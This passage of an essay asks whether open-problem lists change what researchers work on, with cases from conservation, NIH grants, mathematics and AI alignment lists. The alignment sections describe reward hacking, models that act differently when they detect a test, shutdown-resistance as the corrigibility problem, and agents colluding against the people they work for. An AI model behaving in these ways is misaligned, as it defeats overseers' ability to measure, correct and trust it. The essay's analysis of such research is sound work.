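Relevance and effort were only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.29, so differences in relevance account for about 8% of the variation in effort. Jucker and colleagues classed 21 questions as neglected because they were in the upper half for relevance and the lower half for effort, compared with the 25 expected if the two were unrelated. By this measure, ten years after a group of specialists identified the most important questions in their field, the field was distributing its work among them only a little better than chance. Freshwater conservation did particularly badly. Its questions scored among the highest for relevance, but a separate search found 72% more publications on marine conservation than on freshwater conservation over five years.

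This shows how well the literature covered the list, but not whether the list influenced research. There are no unlisted questions to compare with the 100 on the list, and the counts start only in 2009. The 21 neglected questions might have received even less attention without the list, while the popular ones, many of them about climate change, would surely have received plenty. The weak correlation is also hard to interpret. Respondents gave higher scores to topics they knew well, and people know a topic better when others have written a lot about it. Research effort may therefore have raised the relevance scores rather than the other way round, as Jucker and colleagues acknowledge.

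Citations are slightly more informative. By July 2016, 229 papers had cited the list, and 70 of them cited it to justify research on a topic it mentions. Some of those teams may have chosen their topic because of the list, but others probably added the citation afterwards.

### The cost of changing a scientist's topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much it costs to get scientists to change what they work on. Most NIH grants go to scientists who choose their own topics, but the agency also sets money aside for particular topics and calls for proposals on them, much like a problem list with funding attached.

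If a targeted call offered larger grants and better odds than the ordinary competition, and scientists didn't mind changing topic, they would keep applying until the advantage disappeared. The advantage persists, so something must be keeping applicants away, and the size of the advantage indicates how much they dislike changing topic. Myers compared the text of each call with the scientists' earlier papers to measure how far they would have to shift topic. He also allowed for the fact that scientists expect more competition for a bigger pot of money, since ignoring this makes them look less interested in money than they are.

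Myers's main result is that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. An earlier version of the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts this at an extra $1 million a year and calls the change "a qualitatively small difference". In his online appendix, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be a typical one. The difference between these two is one standard deviation, though both are monkey trials of vaccines against viruses.

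Money has some effect on whether scientists apply to a funding call, but how close the topic is to their earlier work matters far more. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the closest 1% to a call's topic has about 100 times as large an effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

The suspicion about juries also applies less to the calls. NIH staff told Myers that they use the calls to fill gaps in areas where the agency has no active grants. Myers (2024) reports in his lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*, that the calls do not appear to go to "hot" topics. If so, their organisers are not simply picking subjects that scientists were about to enter anyway.

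A problem list usually offers no money. If a virologist needs four times the funding to make a modest change of direction, a list is unlikely to move many established scientists very far. It should work best on people who already work close to one of its problems, and on students, who have not yet committed to another topic. This fits what topologists say about Kirby's lists. Switching would be easier in mathematics, where nobody has to replace laboratory equipment that can cost over $100,000 per item. But mathematicians also spend years learning the methods of one subject, and they lose most of the benefit if they leave it.

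Scientists who win a targeted grant tend to stay with their new direction, so a list may need to attract a researcher only once. The targeted grants also led to at least as many publications as ordinary ones, apparently because the scientists who applied for them were more productive.

### Why mathematics is hard to measure

Citations accumulate slowly in mathematics. Hulek and Teschke, in *zbMATH Open as a tool for bibliographical studies*, used a database with almost 50 million references and found that works cited by mathematicians are nearly 18 years old on average. After allowing for the growth of the literature, more than half of a paper's citations come over eight years after publication. Publication takes about 18 months from the first online version, and over two years in algebra and number theory. A study that followed a list for five years would therefore miss most of the response.

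Citations are also a poor measure of what mathematicians value. Schlenker found that the subjects most common in top departments and journals, such as algebraic geometry, tend to have the fewest citations per paper, and that statistics and numerical analysis have many more. If a list drew people from statistics into number theory, their work would seem less influential when measured by citations.

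Searching for papers that mention a problem by name would also miss some solvers, like Schneider, who didn't know that their problem was on a list. In *The “Missing Nobels”*, Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule ranked the 99 most prestigious scientific prizes and found that mathematics receives a large share of them for its size. It may therefore be hard to find an active mathematical topic that has not won a prize to compare with one that has.

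The most stubborn obstacle is the small number of people who work on any one problem. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an unlisted problem attracts two papers in ten years on average, and that listing it raises this by 40%, to 2.8. Suppose also that a few problems are very popular and most are ignored, so that the standard deviation is 5. With 23 listed and 23 unlisted problems, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about

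5 × √(2/23) ≈ 1.5

papers per problem, almost twice the true effect of 0.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level, one would need about 600 problems in each group. Matching the problems on their past activity would reduce this number, but hardly enough for Hilbert's 23, let alone the Clay Institute's seven.

### Conjectures and the standing of a subject

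Comparing whole subjects avoids the problem of small numbers, but it doesn't show the effect of individual lists. Schlenker asked why mathematicians hold some subjects in higher regard than others. The most admired subjects have fewer applications, less funding and fewer jobs, so these do not explain it. He suggests that the admired subjects have more "focus", meaning that their researchers share an interest in a small number of well-known questions. As a rough measure of focus, he counted how many entries in the journal *Mathematical Reviews* contain the word "conjecture". More than 15% do in algebraic geometry and number theory, but hardly any do in statistics.

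Schlenker also found that mathematicians at the better departments tend to move into subjects whose status is rising, so if shared problems give a subject prestige, they probably influence which subjects people choose. But the causation could run the other way, with an admired subject attracting ambitious people who then propose conjectures. Statisticians may also use the word "conjecture" less because they spend more time developing methods.

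Changes within a subject are better evidence than differences between subjects. Differential geometry lost standing between 1984 and 2016, and Schlenker notes that mathematicians proved several of its central conjectures between the late 1970s and the early 2000s, including Thurston's geometrization conjecture. Probability theory gained new central conjectures over the same period, and its standing rose. Both changes would be expected if mathematicians move to subjects with important open problems and leave once those problems are solved. However, these are only two subjects, and growing use in finance and data science may also have raised probability's standing.

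### A study that someone could do

The economists Borjas and Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal with contenders whose early work was about as good. The comparison is reasonable because the choice of winners is partly arbitrary. The congress that awards the medal said in 1994 that past winners were "only a selection from a much larger group" of equally influential mathematicians. According to a summary of the study in *Connected Theorems* (Ju, Xu and Dong, 2025), after the award the winners published less, received fewer citations and supervised fewer students than the contenders, partly because they moved into new areas.

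The same approach would work for problem lists, with the Clay board's unchosen problems or the proposals rejected for Kirby's third list as the runners-up. The conservation workshop voted, so it must have discarded some questions too. Problems rejected as vague, trivial or already solved would have to be left out. If the votes survive, the fairest comparison is between problems just above and just below the cut-off. Two problems a single vote apart are likely to be about equally good and equally ready to be solved, so which one was printed is close to random.

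Specialists who don't know which problems made the list would then go through the literature from ten years before its publication to fifteen or twenty years after. For each problem they would record every serious attempt, whether or not it names the problem, along with who made it and what any newcomers had worked on before. These records could show whether the list had accelerated work, redirected people or only labelled its problems. The specialists should also follow some problems that nobody considered for the list, because the list may have affected the rejected ones too. Contenders for scientific prizes receive fewer citations than expected after losing, and rejected problems might similarly lose people to the listed ones.

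Newer data could help show whether anyone used the solutions. Ju and colleagues built a network of 2.39 million theorems from 141,000 papers, with a link wherever the proof of one theorem cites another. Links between theorems by the same author count for much less. Researchers could use such a network to check whether solutions to listed problems led to more later work than solutions to rejected ones. Ju's network covers only papers with a suitable online version, none from before 1991, so it could be used for the Clay list or Kirby's second list but not for Hilbert's. The scores also depend on the settings, with algebraic geometry ranking above differential geometry under some and below it under others.

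Bloom added Erdős's problems to his website gradually, so those not yet listed could also serve as controls for those already there. He probably didn't add them in random order, though. Only the site's first two years or so would be useful, because AI systems began to work through the whole collection in late 2025.

The editors of the Kourovka Notebook could run an experiment with little disruption by holding back a random half of the new problems for one issue, which would delay those problems by two to four years without excluding any. That delay is short for a subject in which publication alone takes about two years, so the editors would have to count preprints. At the rate of the latest issue, which added 126 problems, collecting 600 for each group would take about ten issues, or roughly thirty years.

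## Open-problem lists in AI alignment and what followed them

Most of the people who wrote the problem lists in AI alignment are still working, and several went on to lead research teams or companies. We can therefore see what they did after publishing a list, but it is hard to tell how much of it they would have done without the list.

### The main lists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, announced an early list on December 23 in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe six research topics, most of them in logic and decision theory, that they thought people would need to understand before building smarter-than-human machines.

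Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other machine-learning researchers wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for a different audience. They thought that talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative, and proposed five problems that were "ready for experimentation today".

At least two more lists appeared in 2026. In February, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) published *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which also identifies who is best placed to work on each problem. In July, the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the second edition of an international list.

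| Date | List | Contents | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein | Six mostly theoretical topics | Foundations for aligning superhuman AI |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Five problems with suggested experiments | Practical research on accidents |
| 2021 | "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", by Dan Hendrycks and three others | Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety | A roadmap for machine-learning researchers |
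| 2022 | "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", by Neel Nanda | Questions about how neural networks work inside, rated by difficulty | Projects for newcomers |
| 2024 | "Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models", by Usman Anwar and many others | 18 challenges and over 200 questions | An agenda for language models |
| 2025 | "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", by Lee Sharkey and many others | Methods, applications and social questions | A shared agenda for one specialty |
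| 2025 | Singapore Consensus, first edition | Risk assessment, development and control | International agreement on priorities |
| 2026 | Ziosi and colleagues | Gaps in consensus, standards and practice | Coordination and less duplication |
| 2026 | Singapore AI Safety Institute | The same three areas, plus society's resilience to failures and misuse | Guidance for research funding |

The later lists have many more authors. Over 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore list, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several Chinese companies. Like Kirby's third list in topology, it probably records priorities its contributors already had, since so many specialists could agree on it.

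Agreement between the lists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors overlap. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both the 2016 and the 2021 lists. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore list and co-wrote the February list, and at least four of his February co-authors also contributed to the Singapore list.

### How the 2016 list came about

*Concrete Problems* is the best case to study in detail because it is short, it describes earlier work on each problem, and ten years have passed since it was published. Amodei told the Future of Life Institute (2016) that he began by looking into the literature. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) counts 170 papers in the resulting survey.

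According to jefftk's blog summary, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei also believed that the most valuable safety research helps solve present-day problems and can be done like any other machine-learning research. This argument was a good way to win over researchers who had no interest in superintelligence. But if the work is useful to anyone building AI products, companies have a reason to do it even without a list of open problems.

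Amodei and his colleagues illustrate all five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

### Side effects

A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything else it might damage. The problem is how to make a system avoid needless damage in general.

A simple idea is to penalise the robot for any difference between the room's current state and its original state. Amodei and his colleagues point out that the robot would then also try to stop people from changing the room. The penalty could instead be based on how the room would have been if the robot had done nothing. That fails if the robot is holding something heavy, since suddenly doing nothing means dropping it.

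Before 2016, there was little work on preventing AI agents' side effects beyond informal writing, such as Stuart Armstrong's 2012 discussion of "reduced impact". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested an experiment in which an agent has a simple goal and many vases are in the way. In 2017, DeepMind published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated test environments. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one that tests whether an agent can reach its destination without irreversibly changing its surroundings.

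Researchers then tried out more careful penalties. Alexander Turner's method, from 2019, gives the agent several unrelated goals and measures how much each action changes its ability to achieve them:

penalty = average of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could do on goal i afterwards. Smashing a vase is costly because it rules out every goal that needs the vase. Gains in ability count as well as losses, so the penalty also discourages the agent from acquiring power it does not need.

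The list most likely framed this problem, and may have redirected a few people to it. It turned scattered remarks into a general question that researchers could test in a simulation, and the tests that followed resemble the ones it proposed. But the people involved already knew each other. Victoria Krakovna, Shane Legg and Laurent Orseau, three of the eight people who wrote the Gridworlds paper, had commented on drafts of *Concrete Problems*. In the same year as the list, Jessica Taylor asked in a MIRI paper (Taylor, 2016) how to get a system to look for a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic". She had also discussed the list with its authors, so her paper was not an independent discovery, but it does suggest that the question would have come up without them.

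Nobody has found a penalty that works in general. Developers of today's AI agents mostly try to limit what the agents can access. The 2026 Singapore list recommends confining agents to closed environments, and its companion report begins with the principle that an agent should have no more access than its task requires.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If the designer instead rewards it for using more bleach, because cleaner offices use more bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

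People knew of such cases long before 2016. The 2014 and 2016 lists both cite a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design a circuit that oscillates. It produced a radio that picked up the signals of nearby computers. Researchers had also developed some theory about agents that tamper with their own reward. *Concrete Problems* argued that these cases had general causes, and named six. One is that the agent sees the world only through imperfect sensors. Another is that a measure that tracks the goal under normal conditions stops doing so when something tries hard to maximise it.

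In 2022 Schulman, one of the list's authors, measured the second effect in language models with Leo Gao and Jacob Hilton. They let a model generate many answers, kept the one that an imperfect automatic judge liked best, and scored it with a better judge. If d measures how far this selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, the better judge's score, relative to where it started, is roughly

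d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive constants. The score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. Up to that point, choosing harder by the imperfect judge improves the answers, and beyond it the answers get worse.

Here the list again mainly affected framing, through the name and the argument for common causes. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), from a different branch of AI research, explains reward hacking with a robot vacuum cleaner that punctures its own bag to collect the same dirt again, and later mentions a broken vase. The research would have happened in any case, since anyone who trains a system with rewards runs into the problem. The problem remains unsolved, and *Learning Theory*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, still includes a misspecified reward among the ways alignment can fail.

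### Scalable oversight

People can't check everything a system does during training. *Concrete Problems* asks how a system can learn what people want from a small number of checks. One proposed experiment gives the agent its reward in only 10% of episodes and tests whether it learns nearly as fast as it would if it were given the reward in every episode.

The best-known result came a year later. 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) names it among its recommended reading, a paper on learning from human preferences by Amodei, Paul Christiano and four others at OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. The system learned a reward r that made their choices likely, assuming that they prefer A to B with probability

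e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. If clip A's total reward is 1 higher than clip B's, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to describe with a formula. OpenAI later used the same approach to train ChatGPT, and it became a standard part of making chatbots.

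"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) has had more practical influence than any other work connected to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but the list did little to bring it about. Christiano and Amodei helped write both. "Concrete Problems" says that its discussion of sparse rewards draws heavily on an earlier essay by one of its authors, and other researchers had trained robots with human feedback in 2014. The list named work that its authors were already planning, much as Hilbert's second problem announced his own later research.

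The term "scalable oversight" caught on, but its meaning has shifted. In 2016 the problem was that checking took too much time. UK AISI has made scalable oversight its initial focus, aiming to train AI systems to be honest, and hopes to support the method with mathematical theory. According to the 2026 Singapore list, developers now use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to verify the oversight itself. Collecting human judgements more efficiently doesn't solve that problem, because people may no longer be able to judge the work.

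### Safe exploration

A learning system has to experiment, and some experiments are disastrous, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Amodei and his colleagues called this problem "arguably the most studied" of their five and referred readers to a long survey from 2015. Engineers already had practical remedies. For example, they could program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it came too close to the ground, or let it experiment only at a height from which it could recover.

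"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed a varied set of environments for testing safe exploration, which means trying new actions without causing serious harm. The environments would contain dangers that a careful agent could foresee. OpenAI released a similar set, Safety Gym, in 2019. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, was one of Safety Gym's three authors. Researchers had already studied safe exploration, as the 2016 paper's review of earlier work shows, so the paper at most brought a shared set of tests forward a little. The problem still matters for robots, but much less for language models, which learn mostly from text that people have already written.

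### Distributional shift

A deployed system may encounter situations that differ from its training data and fail without any sign of uncertainty. In the list's example, a robot that has never seen a pet tries to wash one with soap.

Statisticians had long had a partial remedy, which is to give more weight to training examples that will be common in use. Suppose that 1% of a robot's training images contain pets, compared with 20% of what it will see in the office, and that it misjudges half of the images with pets but only 2% of the others. Its error rate in training is about 2.5%. Counting each pet image 20 times, and the others correspondingly less, predicts the rate in the office:

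0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% = 11.6%.

But in a set of 1,000 training images, this estimate depends mostly on the ten with pets. If no images showed pets, no weighting could reveal the problem.

This is another case of labelling. *Concrete Problems* cites dozens of earlier papers on the subject, and companies already had a reason to work on it, because they lose money when a speech recogniser fails in a noisy room. The list may have persuaded some people to treat such failures as a safety issue. Dan Hendrycks, who began publishing on how to detect unfamiliar inputs later in 2016, wrote the 2021 list with two people who had co-written *Concrete Problems*. Robustness and monitoring are two of its four problems.

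Distributional shift now also takes a form that the 2016 list did not describe. Some models can detect a test and may behave differently in real use. The 2026 Singapore list terms this evaluation awareness and calls for tests that still work when it occurs. More varied training data would not obviously help, since the model is reacting to the test itself.

### The topics outside the five

*Concrete Problems* also mentions, in a line or so each, related topics outside its five problems: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. These topics make a rough comparison group, because the same authors mentioned them to the same readers at the same time.

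Several of these six topics grew substantially. Fairness in machine learning soon had a large annual conference. Transparency, the question of how to understand what complicated systems are doing, grew into interpretability research, which became Olah's main subject and the sole subject of two of the later lists. Research on side effects, one of the five listed problems, stayed small by comparison. A place among the five was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a topic to grow. Being listed may still have had a modest effect, which this comparison can't rule out because the topics differed in many other ways and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said the six had great promise too.

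### Evidence of uptake

Later writers have used the list mainly to organise the subject. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* calls it a "landmark paper" and goes through the five problems in turn. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses it to introduce AI safety, and adds that the 2021 list defines safety more broadly. The more critical *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* compares three of the definitions with real cases to find what they miss. These papers are good evidence that the list shaped how researchers framed the subject, but other frameworks were also in use. The 2020 paper with the vacuum cleaner divides the subject into specification, robustness and assurance, a scheme that two other researchers had proposed in 2018.

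Evidence that *Concrete Problems* changed what researchers worked on is much weaker. Thousands of papers cite it, but a citation in an introduction does not show why the researchers chose their topic. Showing that the list redirected them would require testimony from researchers with no ties to its authors about what they had planned to work on before they read it.

The authors' careers make the list's effect still harder to isolate. Amodei led research at OpenAI and then founded Anthropic with Olah and others. Christiano ran OpenAI's alignment team and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute (MIRI newsletter, June 2024). Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and supervised Hendrycks. They could hire people, buy computing time and suggest thesis topics, and they would probably have supported similar research without the list. The list may have helped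 them get some of these positions, but they were already well regarded in 2016.

### The questions few others were asking

In MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein chose problems on almost the opposite principle. They wanted topics on which people could make progress immediately, but only "uncrowded" ones that ordinary AI research might never solve. They left out methods for proving that a program is correct, which they considered crucial, mainly because a "vibrant community" was already working on them. They also excluded anything that people could safely leave to future AI systems. Researchers who took up such a list would, almost by definition, be changing what they worked on.

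One of the problems is logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that someone who knows exactly how a machine works also knows what it will do, but in practice the machine may be too complicated to work out, and one has to guess. Another problem concerns a machine that designs a smarter successor. The machine might argue that its successor reasons as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's must therefore be sound too. If the machine relies on formal proof, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents it from establishing that its own reasoning is sound. A third problem, corrigibility, is how to design a machine that lets people correct it. It should shut down when someone presses a button, without trying to prevent or cause the press.

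MIRI hoped that the agenda would guide researchers who were new to alignment. Soares, Fallenstein and a few collaborators wrote the six papers that accompanied it. The best-known later result also came from MIRI researchers. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues found a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities over time. If the probabilities were used as prices for bets on the statements, no trader using an efficient program could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. This largely answered the agenda's question about logical uncertainty in theory, but the method is far too slow to use.

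Few people worked on these problems full-time. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that MIRI's work on them, which became known as agent foundations, employed the equivalent of 10 people before that work ended in 2024. It estimates that the whole field of technical AI safety had about 620 people in 2025. Such estimates are rough. For another small theory group, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) gives a range of 1 to 10 people, and a commenter suggests 2. The agenda's ideas spread further than these staff numbers suggest. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) counts 6 research agendas that bear on corrigibility and 24 that bear on the difficulty of specifying human values, though it takes these headings from a 2023 list.

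The agenda thus seems to have redirected a handful of people, many of whom MIRI was paying. Others had already worked on some of its questions. Logicians had studied how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements since the 1950s, and Christiano had proposed a method in 2014. Two years later he helped write *Concrete Problems*, so at least one person moved from questions like these to machine learning.

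### What MIRI later said

Soares wrote in 2020 that a MIRI research effort begun in 2017 had "largely failed". *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), which quotes him, makes clear that this effort was separate from the 2014 agenda and more engineering-heavy. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) likewise reports less progress than expected on the newer research.

MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team in June 2024. According to its newsletter, Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had become "increasingly pessimistic" that such work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI had already made policy and public communication its priorities. Abram Demski, who lost his job, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for over a month and had not yet secured a grant. In a discussion of MIRI's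 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee speaking for himself still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. MIRI's objection was that answering the team's questions would take too long, and nobody there seems to have concluded that they were bad questions.

### Lists with help attached

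Several recent lists came with other kinds of support. Nanda rated his 200 problems by difficulty, wrote software for studying models, and supervised many beginners. He went on to lead interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Any of these may have led a student to take up one of his problems.

Anthropic's list, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, is for outside researchers who want to know what work AI developers will find useful. The company asked members of its alignment team to describe problems they thought important and sorted the answers. Outside researchers could not easily have learned the team's views elsewhere, and the company can act on what they find. But a developer can do alignment research without a public list. The 2025 *Shallow review of technical AI safety* records several safety teams at OpenAI but no public alignment agenda.

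Early in 2025, researchers found that training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. Some of them soon published a list of open problems about this effect, which according to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety "quickly led to a stream of exciting work". The review lists 17 papers on the subject. But the discovery was surprising and easy to follow up, so most of these papers would probably have appeared without the list.

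UK AISI has made the most deliberate attempt to redirect researchers. It wants to turn gaps in alignment research into well-defined questions within established fields such as theoretical computer science, then find experts who don't work on alignment and pay them to answer these questions. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* invites proposals for funding, much as DARPA did with its 23 challenges, many of which were far vaguer. Myers's results on medical research suggest that the institute will have most success with people whose methods already fit one of the questions. Comparing successful applicants with narrowly rejected ones could show how much the funding changed what they worked on, but it would not separate the effect of the money from that of the list.

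## How far the mathematical evidence applies to AI alignment

Several people have cited Hilbert's list as a reason to write one for AI alignment. *Open Problems*, an early post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment, mentions his 23 problems and the Clay Institute's prizes. Its evidence on Hilbert is that mathematicians solved about half of his problems in the twentieth century, which could be true even if they would have worked on the same problems without the list. The post also repeats a story that three unsolved problems in a book by Poincaré inspired Einstein's papers of 1905, but physicists knew about all three before the book.

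In 2026 Ben Pomeranz, who describes himself as fairly new to AI safety, proposed "Hilbert problems for AIS" in *bpomo's shortform*. Leading researchers and funders would meet for a day or more, argue for their priorities and describe the outcomes they want precisely enough for others to verify. They might then bid for these outcomes in an auction, while forecasters estimated what each would cost. Pomeranz considers the objection that such a list would discourage exploration, but thinks people already working on unfashionable ideas would continue anyway. The growth of functional analysis, which Hilbert left off his list, suggests that Pomeranz is right about established researchers. Newcomers are more likely to take the list as a guide to what matters.

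An influential list of alignment problems could do harm, a risk that hardly applies to mathematics, where a bad list mostly wastes people's time. A commenter on *Open Problems* argued that the Manhattan Project would never have published a list of questions whose answers would let someone build a nuclear bomb, and asked whether it was wise to publish one for AI. The post's author planned to publish only problems that reduce the danger, which assumes that one can tell in advance which problems those are. But Pomeranz notes that a good test of an AI system can often also be used to train a more capable one.

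### No agreed test of success

Mathematicians can nearly always agree on whether a proof is correct. Nobody has a comparable test for alignment, since a system that behaves well in every trial may still behave badly later. This should make an alignment list less influential, because solving a listed problem brings little prestige if people can't agree that anyone has solved it. *If there was a millennium equivalent prize for AI alignment* (2022) suggests prizes of $1 million to $10 million, but only for problems with "unambiguous solutions". In reply, one reader seriously proposed giving the first million to whoever clearly defines the alignment problem.

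Software can verify a proof about AI alignment, but people still have to decide whether the theorem is worth knowing. Zarncke (2026), in *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes*, tried to restate each open problem as a claim that is either true or false, and used AI to write some of the mathematics in Lean, a proof checker. One example concerned debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Lean verified a proof that a single mistake by the judge can make a false claim win. A reader of the code objected that this was trivial, since the proof only gives an example where the judge is wrong and so the verdict is wrong. Zarncke largely agreed, but said the example was enough to refute the claim that debate always finds the truth.

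A better reply is that some parts of alignment do allow proofs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, offers open problems to mathematicians with no experience of the field. One of them starts with two programs that can read each other's code, each of which cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They might seem bound to wait for each other forever, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that they cooperate. It concerns any statement φ and any standard set of axioms for arithmetic:

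if the axioms prove "if φ has a proof, then φ", they also prove φ.

Let φ be "both programs cooperate". If φ has a proof, each program will eventually find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem they prove φ, and both programs cooperate. Real programs can't search through proofs of unlimited length, so Levine asks how long the proof of φ has to be, compared with the proof that φ is true if it has a proof.

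Mathematicians could check an answer to this question like any other theorem. It is less clear whether an answer would make AI safer. That depends on whether AI agents will ever deal with each other in this way, and Levine warns that agents this transparent to one another could also collude against the people they work for.

Because alignment lacks a test for solutions, an alignment list can also propose one, as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did in 2016 with its experiment about vases. Hilbert could choose the questions but not what counts as a proof. Without an existing test, alignment lists will probably redirect fewer people than mathematical ones, but they have more scope to frame problems. Even a vague entry can help with framing, as some of Hilbert's did.

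### Problems that change with the systems

The Riemann hypothesis has stayed the same for 167 years, so work from 1900 was still relevant to it in 2000, whereas alignment problems change as AI systems do. Shimi, in *On Solving Problems Before They Appear*, compares alignment research to curing a disease that does not exist yet, with no patients to examine and no way to test a drug. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) asks which of the original reasons for worry researchers have dealt with, which turned out not to be problems, and which have not come up yet. It argues, for example, that overseeing systems less intelligent than people should not be very hard. Success at that is weak evidence about how well people can oversee more intelligent ones.

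An alignment list should therefore have less influence than a mathematical one of the same quality, because it goes out of date sooner. It can be updated, as the Singapore list was after a year, but then researchers may not have time to finish a project before the priorities change. A list can also include problems that don't depend on current systems, such as Levine's question about proofs, which will mean the same in twenty years, but nobody can be sure that such problems will matter for the systems people build.

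### The deadline

If alignment research has to be finished before AI systems become too powerful to correct, accelerating it is worth more than accelerating most mathematics. Suppose a method for checking an AI system's goals is equally likely to be ready in any year from 2027 to 2036, but is useful only if it arrives by the end of 2029. It has a 30% chance of arriving in time, and a problem list that brings it forward by one year raises that chance to 40%.

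Nobody knows how long alignment researchers have before superintelligence arrives. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) put their own measurements of AI progress into a forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

Dates this early also weaken the case for lists, because lists usually work slowly. In Jin and colleagues' study of scientific prizes, prizewinning topics had their largest lead in the tenth year. A student who picks a doctoral topic from a list today may not finish before 2030. A list can still work quickly if it reaches people who are ready to start, or a company with AI agents available. OpenAI moved thousands of agents to the Navier–Stokes problem within days.

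A short deadline also makes a wrong framing more harmful. Mathematicians took 14 years to correct Hilbert's mistake in the twelfth problem, and little depended on it in the meantime. A similar delay in alignment could use up all the available time. It could also be dangerous for a company to treat the solution to a badly framed problem as evidence that its system is safe. An alignment list therefore has more potential for harmful influence than a mathematical one. The strongest counterargument is that alignment has several competing lists and nobody with Hilbert's authority, so a mistake in one list is less likely to mislead everyone. Researchers can also test many of the ideas on existing models, which may expose a mistake sooner.

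### A young field with a few large employers

In a June 2026 post titled *PSA*, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett wrote that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. One reply put the number of people doing "direct alignment work" of any kind at a few hundred. If it is 300, a list that changes what ten people work on redirects about 3% of the field. Alignment researchers also have fewer long-established methods to give up than number theorists, and many are early in their careers. These conditions should make a list more influential in alignment than in mathematics. The papers that quickly followed the 2025 list on wide misbehaviour after narrow training may be an example.

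But in a field this easy to redirect, a surprising result, a new grant programme or a popular supervisor can change what people work on as quickly as a list can, so a list's influence may last only a year. These other influences also make it harder to tell how much of the change was due to the list.

Much alignment research takes place in a few AI companies, which have their own reasons to prefer some problems. According to the same reply to *PSA*, incremental improvements have received much more investment than methods that would keep working however capable AI becomes. In a passage quoted in the replies to bpomo, the scientist Michael Nielsen argues that extra work on "market-supplied safety" is usually wasted, because companies will always find people to do what is profitable. If so, a list of problems that companies need to solve for their products mostly names work that would happen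 anyway. A list of problems they neglect would be more useful, but it would have to persuade people to work on them without the companies' money.

However, companies don't do everything they consider important. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* states that it isn't a list of what the company is working on, so an outsider who takes up one of its suggestions may be doing work that nobody at Anthropic has time for. Having only a few large employers can also make a list more influential, since persuading one research director may redirect more people and computing power than persuading a hundred professors. Academics are another audience. Levine is trying to recruit mathematicians, most of whom don't depend on AI companies for their jobs.

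### What alignment shares with mathematics

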